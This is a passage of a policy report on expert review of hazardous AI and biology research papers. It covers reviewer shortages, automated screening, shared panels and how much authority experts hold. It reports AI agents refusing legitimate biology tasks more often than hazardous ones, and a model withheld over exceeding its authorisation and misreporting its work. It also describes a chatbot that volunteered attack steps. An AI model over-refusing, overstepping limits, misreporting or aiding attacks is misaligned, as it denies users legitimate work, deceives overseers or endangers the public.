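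The cybersecurity workforce is far larger. NIST's *Cybersecurity Workforce Demand* (2025) uses figures from a US database to report 1,251,007 people employed in the field and 457,398 job openings. Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need* reports a 2024 estimate of 5.5 million workers worldwide and a shortfall of 4.8 million. ISC2, the professional association that produced the estimate, bases the shortfall on how many staff people say their organisations need, rather than on the number of vacancies.

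ISC2 gave no such estimate in 2025. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (ISC2, 2025) explains that respondents now considered missing skills a bigger problem than missing staff. Of the more than 16,000 professionals surveyed, 59% reported critical or significant skill needs in their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. AI was the top critical need, according to MeriTalk.

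Few of the millions of people who work in cybersecurity could review a paper on a new way of finding flaws. Many run company defences or check compliance with rules, and have never developed an attack. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who wrote an Atlantic Council report on the supply of hacking tools, told the Lawfare podcast that vulnerability research is "a highly manual field". AI models now do much of the searching, but that can leave qualified people with more to check, as overloaded software maintainers have found.

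Labs don't always need one of the field's leading researchers to review a security paper, because a competent tester can try out the attack.

### Cuts in the US government

American labs have also lost some of the people they might have called for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity at the end of Joe Biden's presidency. The team shrank quickly after Donald Trump returned to office, and at times nobody on it worked only on biosecurity. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. This account comes from former officials who spoke anonymously. A White House official said the administration was committed to addressing the risks, but did not answer questions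 about staffing.

The White House team coordinated agencies and advised political leaders. There is no sign that it reviewed papers for labs, but its members would have known which government scientist to ask about a particular toxin. A lab may now struggle to find that out.

The health agencies have shrunk too. *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling One of America’s Greatest Strategic Assets*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, uses federal personnel data to calculate that the National Institutes of Health lost 21.6% of its staff between September 2024 and May 2026, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lost 28.1%. KFF Health News puts the loss at the National Institutes of Health at about 4,400 people. Neither source counts the biosecurity specialists among them. Some of those who left may now be free to work for labs, so the cuts could have made hiring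 easier for a while. The cuts will probably make hiring harder in the longer term, because these agencies also fund and train younger scientists.

When Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026, the administration revived the White House pandemic office, which had lost its entire staff. OpenAI has briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

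### Small developers

A university group or start-up that releases a biological model may have no qualified reviewer to ask. According to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a good risk assessor should know how people develop biological weapons, where they get stuck, what other tools they could use and what different kinds of attackers want. Carter and Butchello write that many developers have neither access to this expertise nor the money for such an assessment.

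The framework draws partly on interviews with people who had managed, or considered managing, access to biological data or models. The interviewees thought their own resources might carry some risk, but many had reached that view ad hoc, with little guidance. Larger organisations have assessed their own tools, but their methods are too specific for others to copy.

Even well-funded organisations can have trouble finding expert guidance. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropic organisation that builds and funds biological AI models, struggled to find advice on what to release. "We're new to this space," its representative, Girish Patangay, told the National Academies workshop. The organisation brought in outside experts and worked with them on a general framework for its models, which it can reuse without hiring a new panel every time.

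### An invented workload

A hypothetical example shows how much reviewing a group of labs might need. Suppose the labs write 2,000 papers in a year, 10 of them hazardous, and an automatic screen catches 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

The screen flags nine of the ten hazardous papers and 5% of the 1,990 harmless ones, or 99.5 on average. Roughly 92% of the about 109 papers it flags are harmless. If two reviewers each spend eight hours on every flagged paper, they need about 1,740 hours in total.

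The result depends heavily on how often the screen raises a false alarm:

| Harmless papers wrongly flagged | Total papers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Reviewing hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 69% | 460 |
| 5% | 109 | 92% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 208 | 96% | 3,330 |

If screening leaves 5% of the 2,000 papers to review, reading them would take about 1,600 hours, or roughly one person's working year, which several wealthy companies could easily pay for. Reading all 2,000 papers without screening would take 32,000 hours.

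Finding a qualified reviewer for each paper may be harder than finding enough reviewing hours. Suppose six of the 109 papers concern toxins. Two reviewers would need only 96 hours for all six, but the labs might know just three suitable toxin specialists. If one works for a competitor and another helped to write two of the papers, only one specialist could review those two, and a virologist or network security expert with spare hours could not take the others' place.

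False alarms may also make reviewers careless. With about 11 harmless papers for every hazardous one, a reviewer who approved everything would be right more than 90% of the time. A lab could guard against this by occasionally testing reviewers with an old paper that experts had already judged hazardous.

If a biosecurity generalist first spent half an hour on each flagged paper and cleared three-quarters of the false alarms, about 34 papers would remain for the specialists, and the total would fall to about 600 hours. This assumes that the generalist would never clear a hazardous paper by mistake.

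The hypothetical screen flags 5.4% of all papers, which is not far from the share that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has sent to ethics review. In 2023, that was 502 submissions, or 3.77% of the total (NeurIPS, 2023), down from 4.37% a year earlier. Those reviews cover many kinds of ethical concerns, so the number of biological or security hazards among them must be much smaller.

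### Screening by keyword and language model

The simplest automatic screen searches for worrying words. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) applied three word lists of different lengths to a collection of coronavirus papers. The shortest list removed 0.46% of the papers and the longest removed 70.40%. The lists were used to clean training data for AI models, but a lab that wrote its own list to screen papers before publication would also have to decide how long to make it, and a list that flagged 70% of papers would save reviewers very little work.

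*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined a word list with a language model to study bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. The study searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 of these preprints from 2024 and 2025 for listed organisms, laboratory techniques and policy terms, and kept 2,361.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score the 1,000 most recent of these preprints from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern and three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers devised the other five to detect details such as production methods. The model scored every preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged the 232 preprints that averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria.

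The study began with more than 50,000 preprints, but the language model assessed only 1,000 of them for the main result. If it had flagged the other 1,361 keyword matches at the same rate, there would have been about 550 flagged preprints. Reviewing them at 16 hours each would take nearly 9,000 hours.

The researchers tested the screen on 500 random bioRxiv preprints that had not matched the word list, and on 500 preprints from a server used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Both groups scored close to zero on average, which suggests that the screen can recognise ordinary papers. But 500 is too few to rule out rare misses. Even if none of the 500 bioRxiv preprints were hazardous, up to about 300 of the roughly 50,000 that the word search rejected could be, at 95% confidence.

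The scores also depended on the model used. The keyword-matched preprints averaged 1.16 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's downloadable models. A lab that kept the threshold at 3 but switched models could therefore have a very different set of papers to review.

GPT-4.1's scores also varied across the three runs. Sharma and colleagues measured consistency on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common rule requires 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and eight reached 0.67, one of them only after rounding. Two of the least consistent criteria covered synthesis routes (0.33) and weaponisation details (0.40), which are among the details a reviewer would most want to find. High consistency would not have shown that the scores were right, because a model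 can repeat the same mistake in every run.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that human experts didn't check their work on a large scale. They also looked only at titles and abstracts, but the most hazardous details are usually in the methods, the supplementary files or the code. They don't claim that the flagged preprints would enable anyone to cause harm.

The detergent paper would probably pass a screen like this, just as it could pass a lab's screening questions. An AI lab could screen its own papers better by giving a model the full text and code and asking what else the method could do. It could also ask authors to declare what their training data contain. Human screeners need clearer criteria too. Richard Sever, whose organisation ran bioRxiv, told the National Academies workshop that the server's checks become more thorough as the apparent risk rises, but added: "We need a process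 for knowing what is something we should worry about."

### Shared reviewer pools

A lab that needs a toxin specialist for six papers a year can't offer that person a full-time job, but ten labs together might. Sharing reviewers would also give each specialist more cases to learn from.

NeurIPS already runs a shared pool for ethics reviews. It recruits reviewers through an open call and, in its 2025 instructions, asked each to take up to five papers. It does not publicly label the submissions it sends for ethics review, and it hides the reviewers' names from authors (NeurIPS, 2026). A hazard panel should also keep its list of papers private.

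The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes journals, has a standing committee for papers that raise dual-use concerns. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the committee had asked authors for changes but the society had never rejected a paper on safety or security grounds. Members of a standing committee can draw on their experience with similar cases, which a lab loses if it finds new reviewers for each paper.

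At machine-learning conferences, submissions can quickly outgrow the shared pool of reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). If papers were still flagged for ethics review at the 2023 rate, about 1,160 of the 2026 submissions would need it. Giving each of those papers one review would take more than 230 reviewers, each handling five papers. Technical reviewers are also scarce. Conference organisers interviewed for *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) said they received fewer qualified reviews than a fair evaluation needs.

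*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes that every submission name one of its authors as a reviewer, so that the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. This suits technical review, since people who write machine-learning papers can usually judge them, but 100 more papers on protein models might not add a single toxin specialist. Labs could adapt the idea by each contributing specialist time, or money to hire specialists, according to how many sensitive papers they submit.

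### Training

Training can help by teaching authors to notice when a paper needs expert review and by preparing more specialists to do the reviewing. Teaching authors should be much quicker.

Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios that could serve as teaching material. One is designing proteins that remain stable during a weapon's storage or delivery. They also list features that may raise a model's risk, such as training on new experimental data and being able to work across many organisms. A machine-learning researcher with these lists would have a fair chance of seeing that the detergent paper needs a biologist's opinion. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for public scoring guides vetted by biosecurity experts.

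Imperiale wants researchers to receive such training before they begin a project. He thinks the publication stage is "way too late" to stop dangerous work, and that researchers restricted by one journal may try others. A lab could act on this by inviting a biologist to the project's planning meeting.

Training new reviewers takes longer, and no short course can replace years of laboratory experience. It is probably easier to teach a toxin specialist what model weights are and how people retrain them than to teach a machine-learning engineer how toxins behave. A lab can also have a biologist and an engineer review a paper together instead of looking for one person who knows both fields. The hypothetical workload already allows for two reviewers per paper, so this would add no hours.

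Reviewers also need practice on real cases. Labs could remove the hazardous details from old cases and let trainees compare their decisions with those of experienced reviewers. Where the experienced reviewers disagreed, trainees should see both opinions, or they might mistake one reviewer's level of caution for the correct answer.

### Models as assistants

AI models are now good enough at biology that a lab might be tempted to use one as a reviewer. In April 2025, AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI's o3 scored in the 95th percentile of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. The experts answered questions in their own specialities that they had not helped to write. Labs have released much stronger models since then.

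The test's multiple-choice questions cover why an experiment went wrong and what might fix it. The answers are hard to find online, so a high score is good evidence of practical knowledge. But a reviewer must work out what is already public, which attackers a paper would help, and how much it would help defenders, and the test covers none of this. A virologist or model with a perfect score might still not know whether a particular paragraph was safe to publish.

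A high score is still useful to a reviewer because if a freely available model can already explain the difficult step in a paper, publishing that step gives an attacker less additional help.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on something closer to a reviewer's task. Fourteen experts wrote 107 biological tasks. They based 61 on legitimate published research, much of it described in alarming language, and hid a hazard in the other 46, such as a request to help produce an unnamed protein that was a toxin. Across 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them, the systems refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

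Much of this came from automatic filters, which react to words such as "pathogen" before the model has examined the data. The researchers therefore asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks this way, compared with 13% when they were asked to carry them out. The researchers call these results preliminary because the filters still blocked many tasks before the models could judge them. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer who missed four out of five hidden hazards would be of little use.

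*Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 51 published language-technology papers, likewise concludes that language models "cannot yet act as fair or reliable judges" of misuse risk.

Models can still save a human reviewer time. A model could search for earlier publications of the same method, or compare the paper with its code to find details removed from one but left in the other. It could also explain the machine learning to a biologist. The reviewer can check this work more easily than a bare risk score. To avoid being swayed, the reviewer should write down a first opinion before reading the model's output.

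In the tests by Wintermute and colleagues, GPT-5.5's filter alone blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, so an outside biologist with an ordinary commercial account might not be able to use the model to review the paper. A lab could give her a less restricted version on its own secure system, which would also keep the draft away from other companies.

Before relying on such an assistant, the lab should test it on papers that experts have already judged. The lab's own unpublished decisions, if it has kept a record of them, would be a fairer test than famous cases such as the mousepox paper, because the model was probably trained on the arguments about those cases.

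## Whether the experts advise or decide

A lab has to decide in advance what happens when a reviewer objects. Most outside experts who work with AI labs can only give advice, and the lab may publish over their objections. A few people can do more than advise. For example, a journal editor can reject a paper, and a committee that holds sensitive data can refuse to share it.

### Degrees of authority

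Suppose the toxin specialist has read the detergent paper and wants the lab to keep the weights private, but the authors want to release them. Whether the lab releases them depends on how much authority it has given her.

| Authority | Rule | What happens to the weights if she objects |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted | The lab asks for her opinion | The lab can release them without answering her |
| Owed a written reply | The lab must answer each objection in writing | The lab can release them, but someone has to put a reason on record |
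| Veto | The lab may publish unless she objects | They stay private if she objects in time |
| Sign-off required | The lab may publish only after she approves | They stay private until she changes her mind |
| Custody | She, or her organisation, holds the material | The paper can appear, but she decides who gets the weights |

If the expert never answers, the lab can publish under a veto but has to wait under a sign-off rule. OpenAI has chosen the more cautious default for some of its training and testing. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if the company's monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a lab used the same default for papers, one specialist's holiday could hold up harmless work, so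 the lab would need a deputy who knows the same field.

An expert with custody of the material has complete control over it but no say over the text. Custody also works only while nobody else has a copy. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop, "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control."

An expert can have different authority over different parts of a paper. A lab might only consult a toxin specialist about the wording but require her approval to release the model's weights, because the weights would save an attacker the most work.

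### Where existing arrangements fall

Most existing arrangements give experts little formal power, and those that cover AI labs mostly concern models.

| Reviewer | Authority | Who has the last word | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Consulted | Chief executive or a delegate, unless the board steps in | Models |
| Outside experts at OpenAI | Consulted if the group wishes | The same | Models |
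| METR at Anthropic | Consulted, with a right to publish its findings | Anthropic | Models and safety practices |
| Google DeepMind's virologists and chemists | Consulted | Executives | Models |
| UK and US government testers | Consulted by voluntary agreement | The lab | Models |
| US biosecurity advisory board | Consulted | Authors, journals and funding agencies | Papers |
| Journal editors | Sign-off for their own journal | The editor | Papers |
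| IBBIS's access committee | Custody | The committee | Data and code behind papers |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out detailed decision rules. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews a model's test results and safeguards before release. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms, so it could replace a member who objected too often when the term ended. It also chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions within the group.

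An outside biologist has even less influence over the decision, because the biologist advises a group that itself advises an executive. The group may ask for independent expert opinion, and OpenAI treats any answer as one part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, likewise allows it to seek such advice but does not require it. Neither document requires OpenAI to reply to the biologist.

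OpenAI's board can reverse the executive's decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these matters. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it named a machine-learning professor, a technology chief executive, a retired general and a former Sony executive as members. None of them was a biologist, so the committee would need its own expert advice on biological questions. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware oblige the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This requirement doesn't give experts a vote on those decisions.

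Advice can still have large consequences. It can lead a company to withhold a model, at least when its leaders agree with the concern. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal tests and expert assessments led the company to conclude in August 2026 that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model. OpenAI then required its strictest security for work on Astra and kept many tasks on hold until they met the new standard. The experts had no formal power to stop anything, but OpenAI had already committed to stronger safeguards for models at that level. The following month, it decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the model's problems with staying within its authorisation and reporting on its own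 work.

A lab could make a similar commitment for papers. The National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) suggests that experts review a model before publication if it can design a new pathogen with high fidelity. The lab could go further and write down which reviewer findings would keep the weights private. Executives would then find it harder to change the standard after seeing an impressive result.

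Rules also depend on the people who carry them out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes the report. The company has since said it will revise the framework and intends to involve external organisations. In December 2025 it had announced plans for a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, describes as an advisory group. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, again covers models, from training to deployment. None of these documents appears to set rules for research papers.

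#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The most an outside evaluator can do at Anthropic is tell the public what it found. No level of access appears to let an evaluator stop a release. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a level between METR's and SecureBio's, where evaluators receive more information than SecureBio and may publish without approval. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators who are new to its models. Anthropic has its own information-hazard review for papers, but it doesn't seem to have said publicly who makes the final decision.

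Google DeepMind's system of multiple approvals seems to come closest to requiring expert sign-off for papers, but there is no public sign that any of the approvers must be a biologist or security expert. A lab with such a process could easily require an expert's approval for papers that involve biology or hacking.

#### Governments and funders

Government testers have no power over papers either, and the US executive order on model testing gives them none.

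Funders could have more influence because they can set conditions before any results exist. In the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025), Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested that funders could require guidance on tiers of risk. Brase doubted that government funders would have the motivation or expertise to do this alone. Girish Patangay, whose organisation funds and builds models, thought researchers were better placed to assess their own systems and that funders could give them tools and training. These proposals would have little effect on an AI company that pays for its own research.

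### The bird-flu papers

The best-known test of advisers' power over papers came in 2011. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted journal papers about H5N1 bird-flu viruses they had modified. The viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human influenza.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended leaving details of the methods out of Kawaoka's and Fouchier's papers. A World Health Organization panel then supported full publication because of the research's value to public health. In March 2012 the US board considered revised manuscripts and changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Nature and Science published the papers in full that spring and summer.

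Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the US board, told the workshop that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health had not followed the board's first recommendation. The advice still had some effect. The papers waited for months while scientists and governments argued about them, and the authors revised their manuscripts. Whether the board should have had binding power depends on which of its two opinions was right, and nobody can test that safely. If its first recommendation had been binding, the board might have had less reason to reconsider.

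The result would also have depended on the voting rule. Fouchier's paper won a two-thirds majority, but if the rule had required unanimity, any one of the six dissenters could have blocked it.

The Dutch government did have binding power. It treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export, so he needed a licence to send the revised version abroad, which he received in April 2012. The licence was separate from the board's advice, and the officials who issued it had legal authority over him, which no consultant has over a lab.

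Restrictions can also do harm. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the workshop that scientists know too little about the H5N1 viruses now circulating in birds, cows and other animals, partly because research on them has been so difficult. Her example is a reason to require a board with a veto to consider the benefits of research as well as its dangers. But she was talking about restrictions on research as well as publication, so it doesn't show how much harm cutting the 2012 papers would have done.

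### What journals and data custodians can refuse

The American Society for Microbiology set up its dual-use committee after the bird-flu dispute. A varied group of experts discusses each case in depth. Authors have a strong reason to accept the committee's requested changes because the society's journals can reject their papers. By 2025, the society had not rejected any paper on safety or security grounds.

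That record may mean that the changes were enough to make every paper safe, that authors with more dangerous results sent them elsewhere, or that the committee was reluctant to recommend rejection. Knowing how many papers it examined and how much it asked authors to remove would help explain the record. A committee that never rejects anything could still be doing its job well, because most dual-use papers need only small cuts.

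If an editor refuses a paper, the authors can submit it to another journal. Several workshop participants noted that scientists at companies also have less reason to publish in traditional journals. An AI lab can put the paper on its own website the same day.

A refusal is easier to accept if the author has another place to share the work. Staff at Dryad, a repository for research data, check every submission. If they decide not to publish one, they refer its authors to repositories with stricter access controls. A lab could likewise arrange for a custodian to hold the detergent weights, so that the toxin specialist could object to open release without blocking all use of them.

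IBBIS already decides who can access the restricted material from Microsoft's study of DNA screening, although *Science* decided whether to publish the paper. Custody gives the experts binding power with fairly limited consequences, because a refusal affects only one applicant. It is less suitable for material that is useful only if many people can build on it. Brase also warned that gradual sharing may be impossible for some products, because a person either has access to a biological design system or doesn't.

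### David Relman's chatbot test

Some experts who test models have found that they have little control over how the lab responds. SFist summarises a 2026 New York Times report in which David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford, described testing a chatbot. The chatbot explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and, as part of a hypothetical attack, identified a weakness in a large transport system. It also suggested steps he had not asked about. The company added safeguards after his test, but Relman considered them insufficient.

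Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that outputs like those in the report reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. Outsiders can't judge whether Relman or the company was right about the safeguards without knowing what they were.

The company had consulted Relman and acted on his findings, but he had no say in whether its response was good enough. A right to a written reply would not have settled that either. METR received reasons for some of the recommendations OpenAI rejected, and it could at least publish its disagreement about danger thresholds.

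A contract could give experts the right to test a fix before release without giving them a veto. For a paper, they would see the final version, including the code and supplementary files, before the lab published it. This would take little time and would catch dangerous information that the lab had removed from the text but left in the code.

### Five reviewers and one paper

A lab that uses a panel has to decide how many objections should stop a paper. For example, five reviewers might judge every paper independently, each objecting to 10% of safe papers and 60% of dangerous ones.

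| Objections needed to block a paper | Safe papers blocked | Dangerous papers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One (a single veto) | 41% | 99% |
| Two | 8% | 91% |
| Three (a majority) | 1% | 68% |
| Four | 0.05% | 34% |
| Five (unanimity) | Almost none | 8% |

If any one of the five reviewers can veto a paper, a safe paper gets through only if all five approve it. Each approves a safe paper 90% of the time, so the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the panel blocks the other 41%. A dangerous paper gets through only if all five miss the danger. Each misses it 40% of the time, so the chance is 0.4⁵, or 1%. If blocking a paper takes a majority, the panel blocks a dangerous paper when at least three reviewers object. The chances of exactly three, four and five objections are about 35%, 26% and 8%, and the unrounded figures add up to 68%.

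False alarms matter a lot because most of the papers a panel sees will be safe. In the invented workload, the automatic screen sent reviewers about 109 papers a year, nine of them hazardous. A majority rule would block fewer than one harmless paper a year but let through about three hazardous ones. Blocking every paper that drew at least two objections would stop two more hazardous papers a year, but it would also block eight harmless ones.

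Letting any one expert veto a paper would block about 33 more harmless papers a year than requiring two objections, but only 0.7 more hazardous ones on average, or roughly 47 harmless papers for each extra hazardous one. This could be worthwhile if the hazard were a pandemic and "blocking" meant giving the weights only to vetted applicants, but it would be hard to justify if the danger were modest and all 47 papers had to stay secret.

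Each reviewer on a panel can end up with something close to a veto even if nobody chose that rule, as happened when Microsoft's researchers tried to satisfy every reviewer of their screening paper. A lab that wants a different rule should announce it before reviewers read the draft, so that nobody can choose the rule to suit the result.

These percentages also apply only if an author gets a single attempt. Suppose three journals had similar, independent panels that each stopped a dangerous paper 68% of the time. An author who tried all three would also have a 68% chance of getting past at least one of them.

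### When the reviewers share a blind spot

Real reviewers often make the same mistakes, especially if they trained in the same field. Suppose all five are virologists, and 30% of dangerous papers are dangerous because of toxin chemistry that none of them understands. If each reviewer spots about 86% of the other dangerous papers, each still spots 60% of dangerous papers overall.

A single veto now stops only 70% of dangerous papers instead of 99%, while a majority rule still stops 68%. If the reviewers' false alarms remain independent, the single veto still blocks 41% of safe papers, so it gives the lab many more false alarms than a majority rule and almost no extra protection.

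The same things can also alarm several reviewers. Suppose 5% of safe papers contain language that makes all five reviewers object. Each reviewer still wrongly objects to 10% of safe papers overall, and their other false alarms are independent. A majority would then block about 5% of safe papers instead of 1%. A single veto would block 28% instead of 41%, because more of the false alarms would fall on the same papers. If the five reviewers always agreed, they would be equivalent to one reviewer under any voting rule.

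Replacing one virologist with a toxin specialist helps only if the voting rule lets her change the outcome. Suppose she spots 60% of the toxin dangers and is as good as her colleagues at everything else. The panel would stop 88% of dangerous papers if any one member could veto a paper, but still only 68% if a majority had to object, because the four virologists would outvote her on toxin papers.

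A lab could keep specialists from being outvoted in their own fields by giving each one a veto there and using a majority or two-objection rule for everything else. Discussion can also help because virologists may change their votes once a toxin specialist explains the danger. But the reviewers should write down their opinions separately before they talk, or the most confident person may persuade the others to make the same mistake.

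Imperiale recommended what he called a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several imperfect checks together catch most dangers. This works as long as the checks don't all miss the same dangers.

### Whether experts should have binding power

The case for having experts advise rather than decide is that someone with a wider view should make the final decision. A toxin specialist can estimate the danger of releasing a model's weights, but she may know little about their value to vaccine makers or chemists. She also has reason to be cautious, because people might blame her if a paper she approved contributed to an attack, but nobody would thank her if it helped to produce a vaccine.

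A lab's executives have a wider view than its expert reviewers, but they are biased toward publication because the company gets the attention and commercial benefit from an impressive paper, while other people bear most of the harm if someone misuses it. Giving executives the last word avoids an expert's excessive caution but introduces this bias. An independent panel that included both biosecurity experts and likely users of the research would come closer to weighing the benefits and risks of publication.

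Supporters of binding power can also point out that a lab can reverse a decision to withhold a paper but not a decision to publish it. "You can't close the door after the horse has bolted," Richard Sever, whose organisation ran the preprint server bioRxiv, told the workshop. Delay also has drawbacks, as the botulinum case showed, so the argument is stronger for a short delay than for permanent secrecy.

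A veto that a company grants voluntarily may be a weak check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be a meaningful check. He says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and he also questions METR's independence and staffing. He was writing in September, before Anthropic announced that METR could publish without its approval. That right gives METR real influence, because ignoring a serious public warning would hurt the company. But Anthropic could end the arrangement, so Gyges's main point still applies.

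Public warnings are less useful for papers than for models. METR can say that a model is dangerous without telling anyone how to misuse it, but a biologist who publicly objects to a paragraph may lead attackers to it. The biologist might safely give the public a very general warning before publication, but afterwards even a vague warning could make people search the paper. Experts who review papers can therefore put less public pressure on a lab than experts who review models, which gives them a stronger claim to the power to make binding decisions.

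Giving reviewers binding power could also make labs less willing to consult them. A lab that expects a veto might choose a lenient reviewer, or describe a paper so narrowly that it is never sent for review. Letting an outside body choose the reviewers would address only the first problem. To address the second, the lab would also need to record which papers it did not send for review, so that someone could check a sample later.

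These arguments favour limiting a veto to the worst cases. One workshop participant said that "the strongest mitigation strategies should be limited to the most serious threats." A lab could require an expert's sign-off for a short list of material, such as methods that make a pathogen spread more easily or working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed. For other papers, it could commit to answering the expert in writing. The detergent paper would probably need only a written reply, unless the specialist found that the model also worked well on toxins.

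The lab could also let an expert delay a paper for 30 days but not block it permanently. Meanwhile, a second specialist would read the disputed part. If the second specialist shared the concern, the material would stay private or go to a custodian. If not, an executive could still publish it, but would have to sign a statement of reasons and send it to the board. OpenAI has accepted a similar duty for models, promising to acknowledge publicly if it lowers its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. For a paper, the statement should remain confidential because it would explain which passage worried the expert and why.
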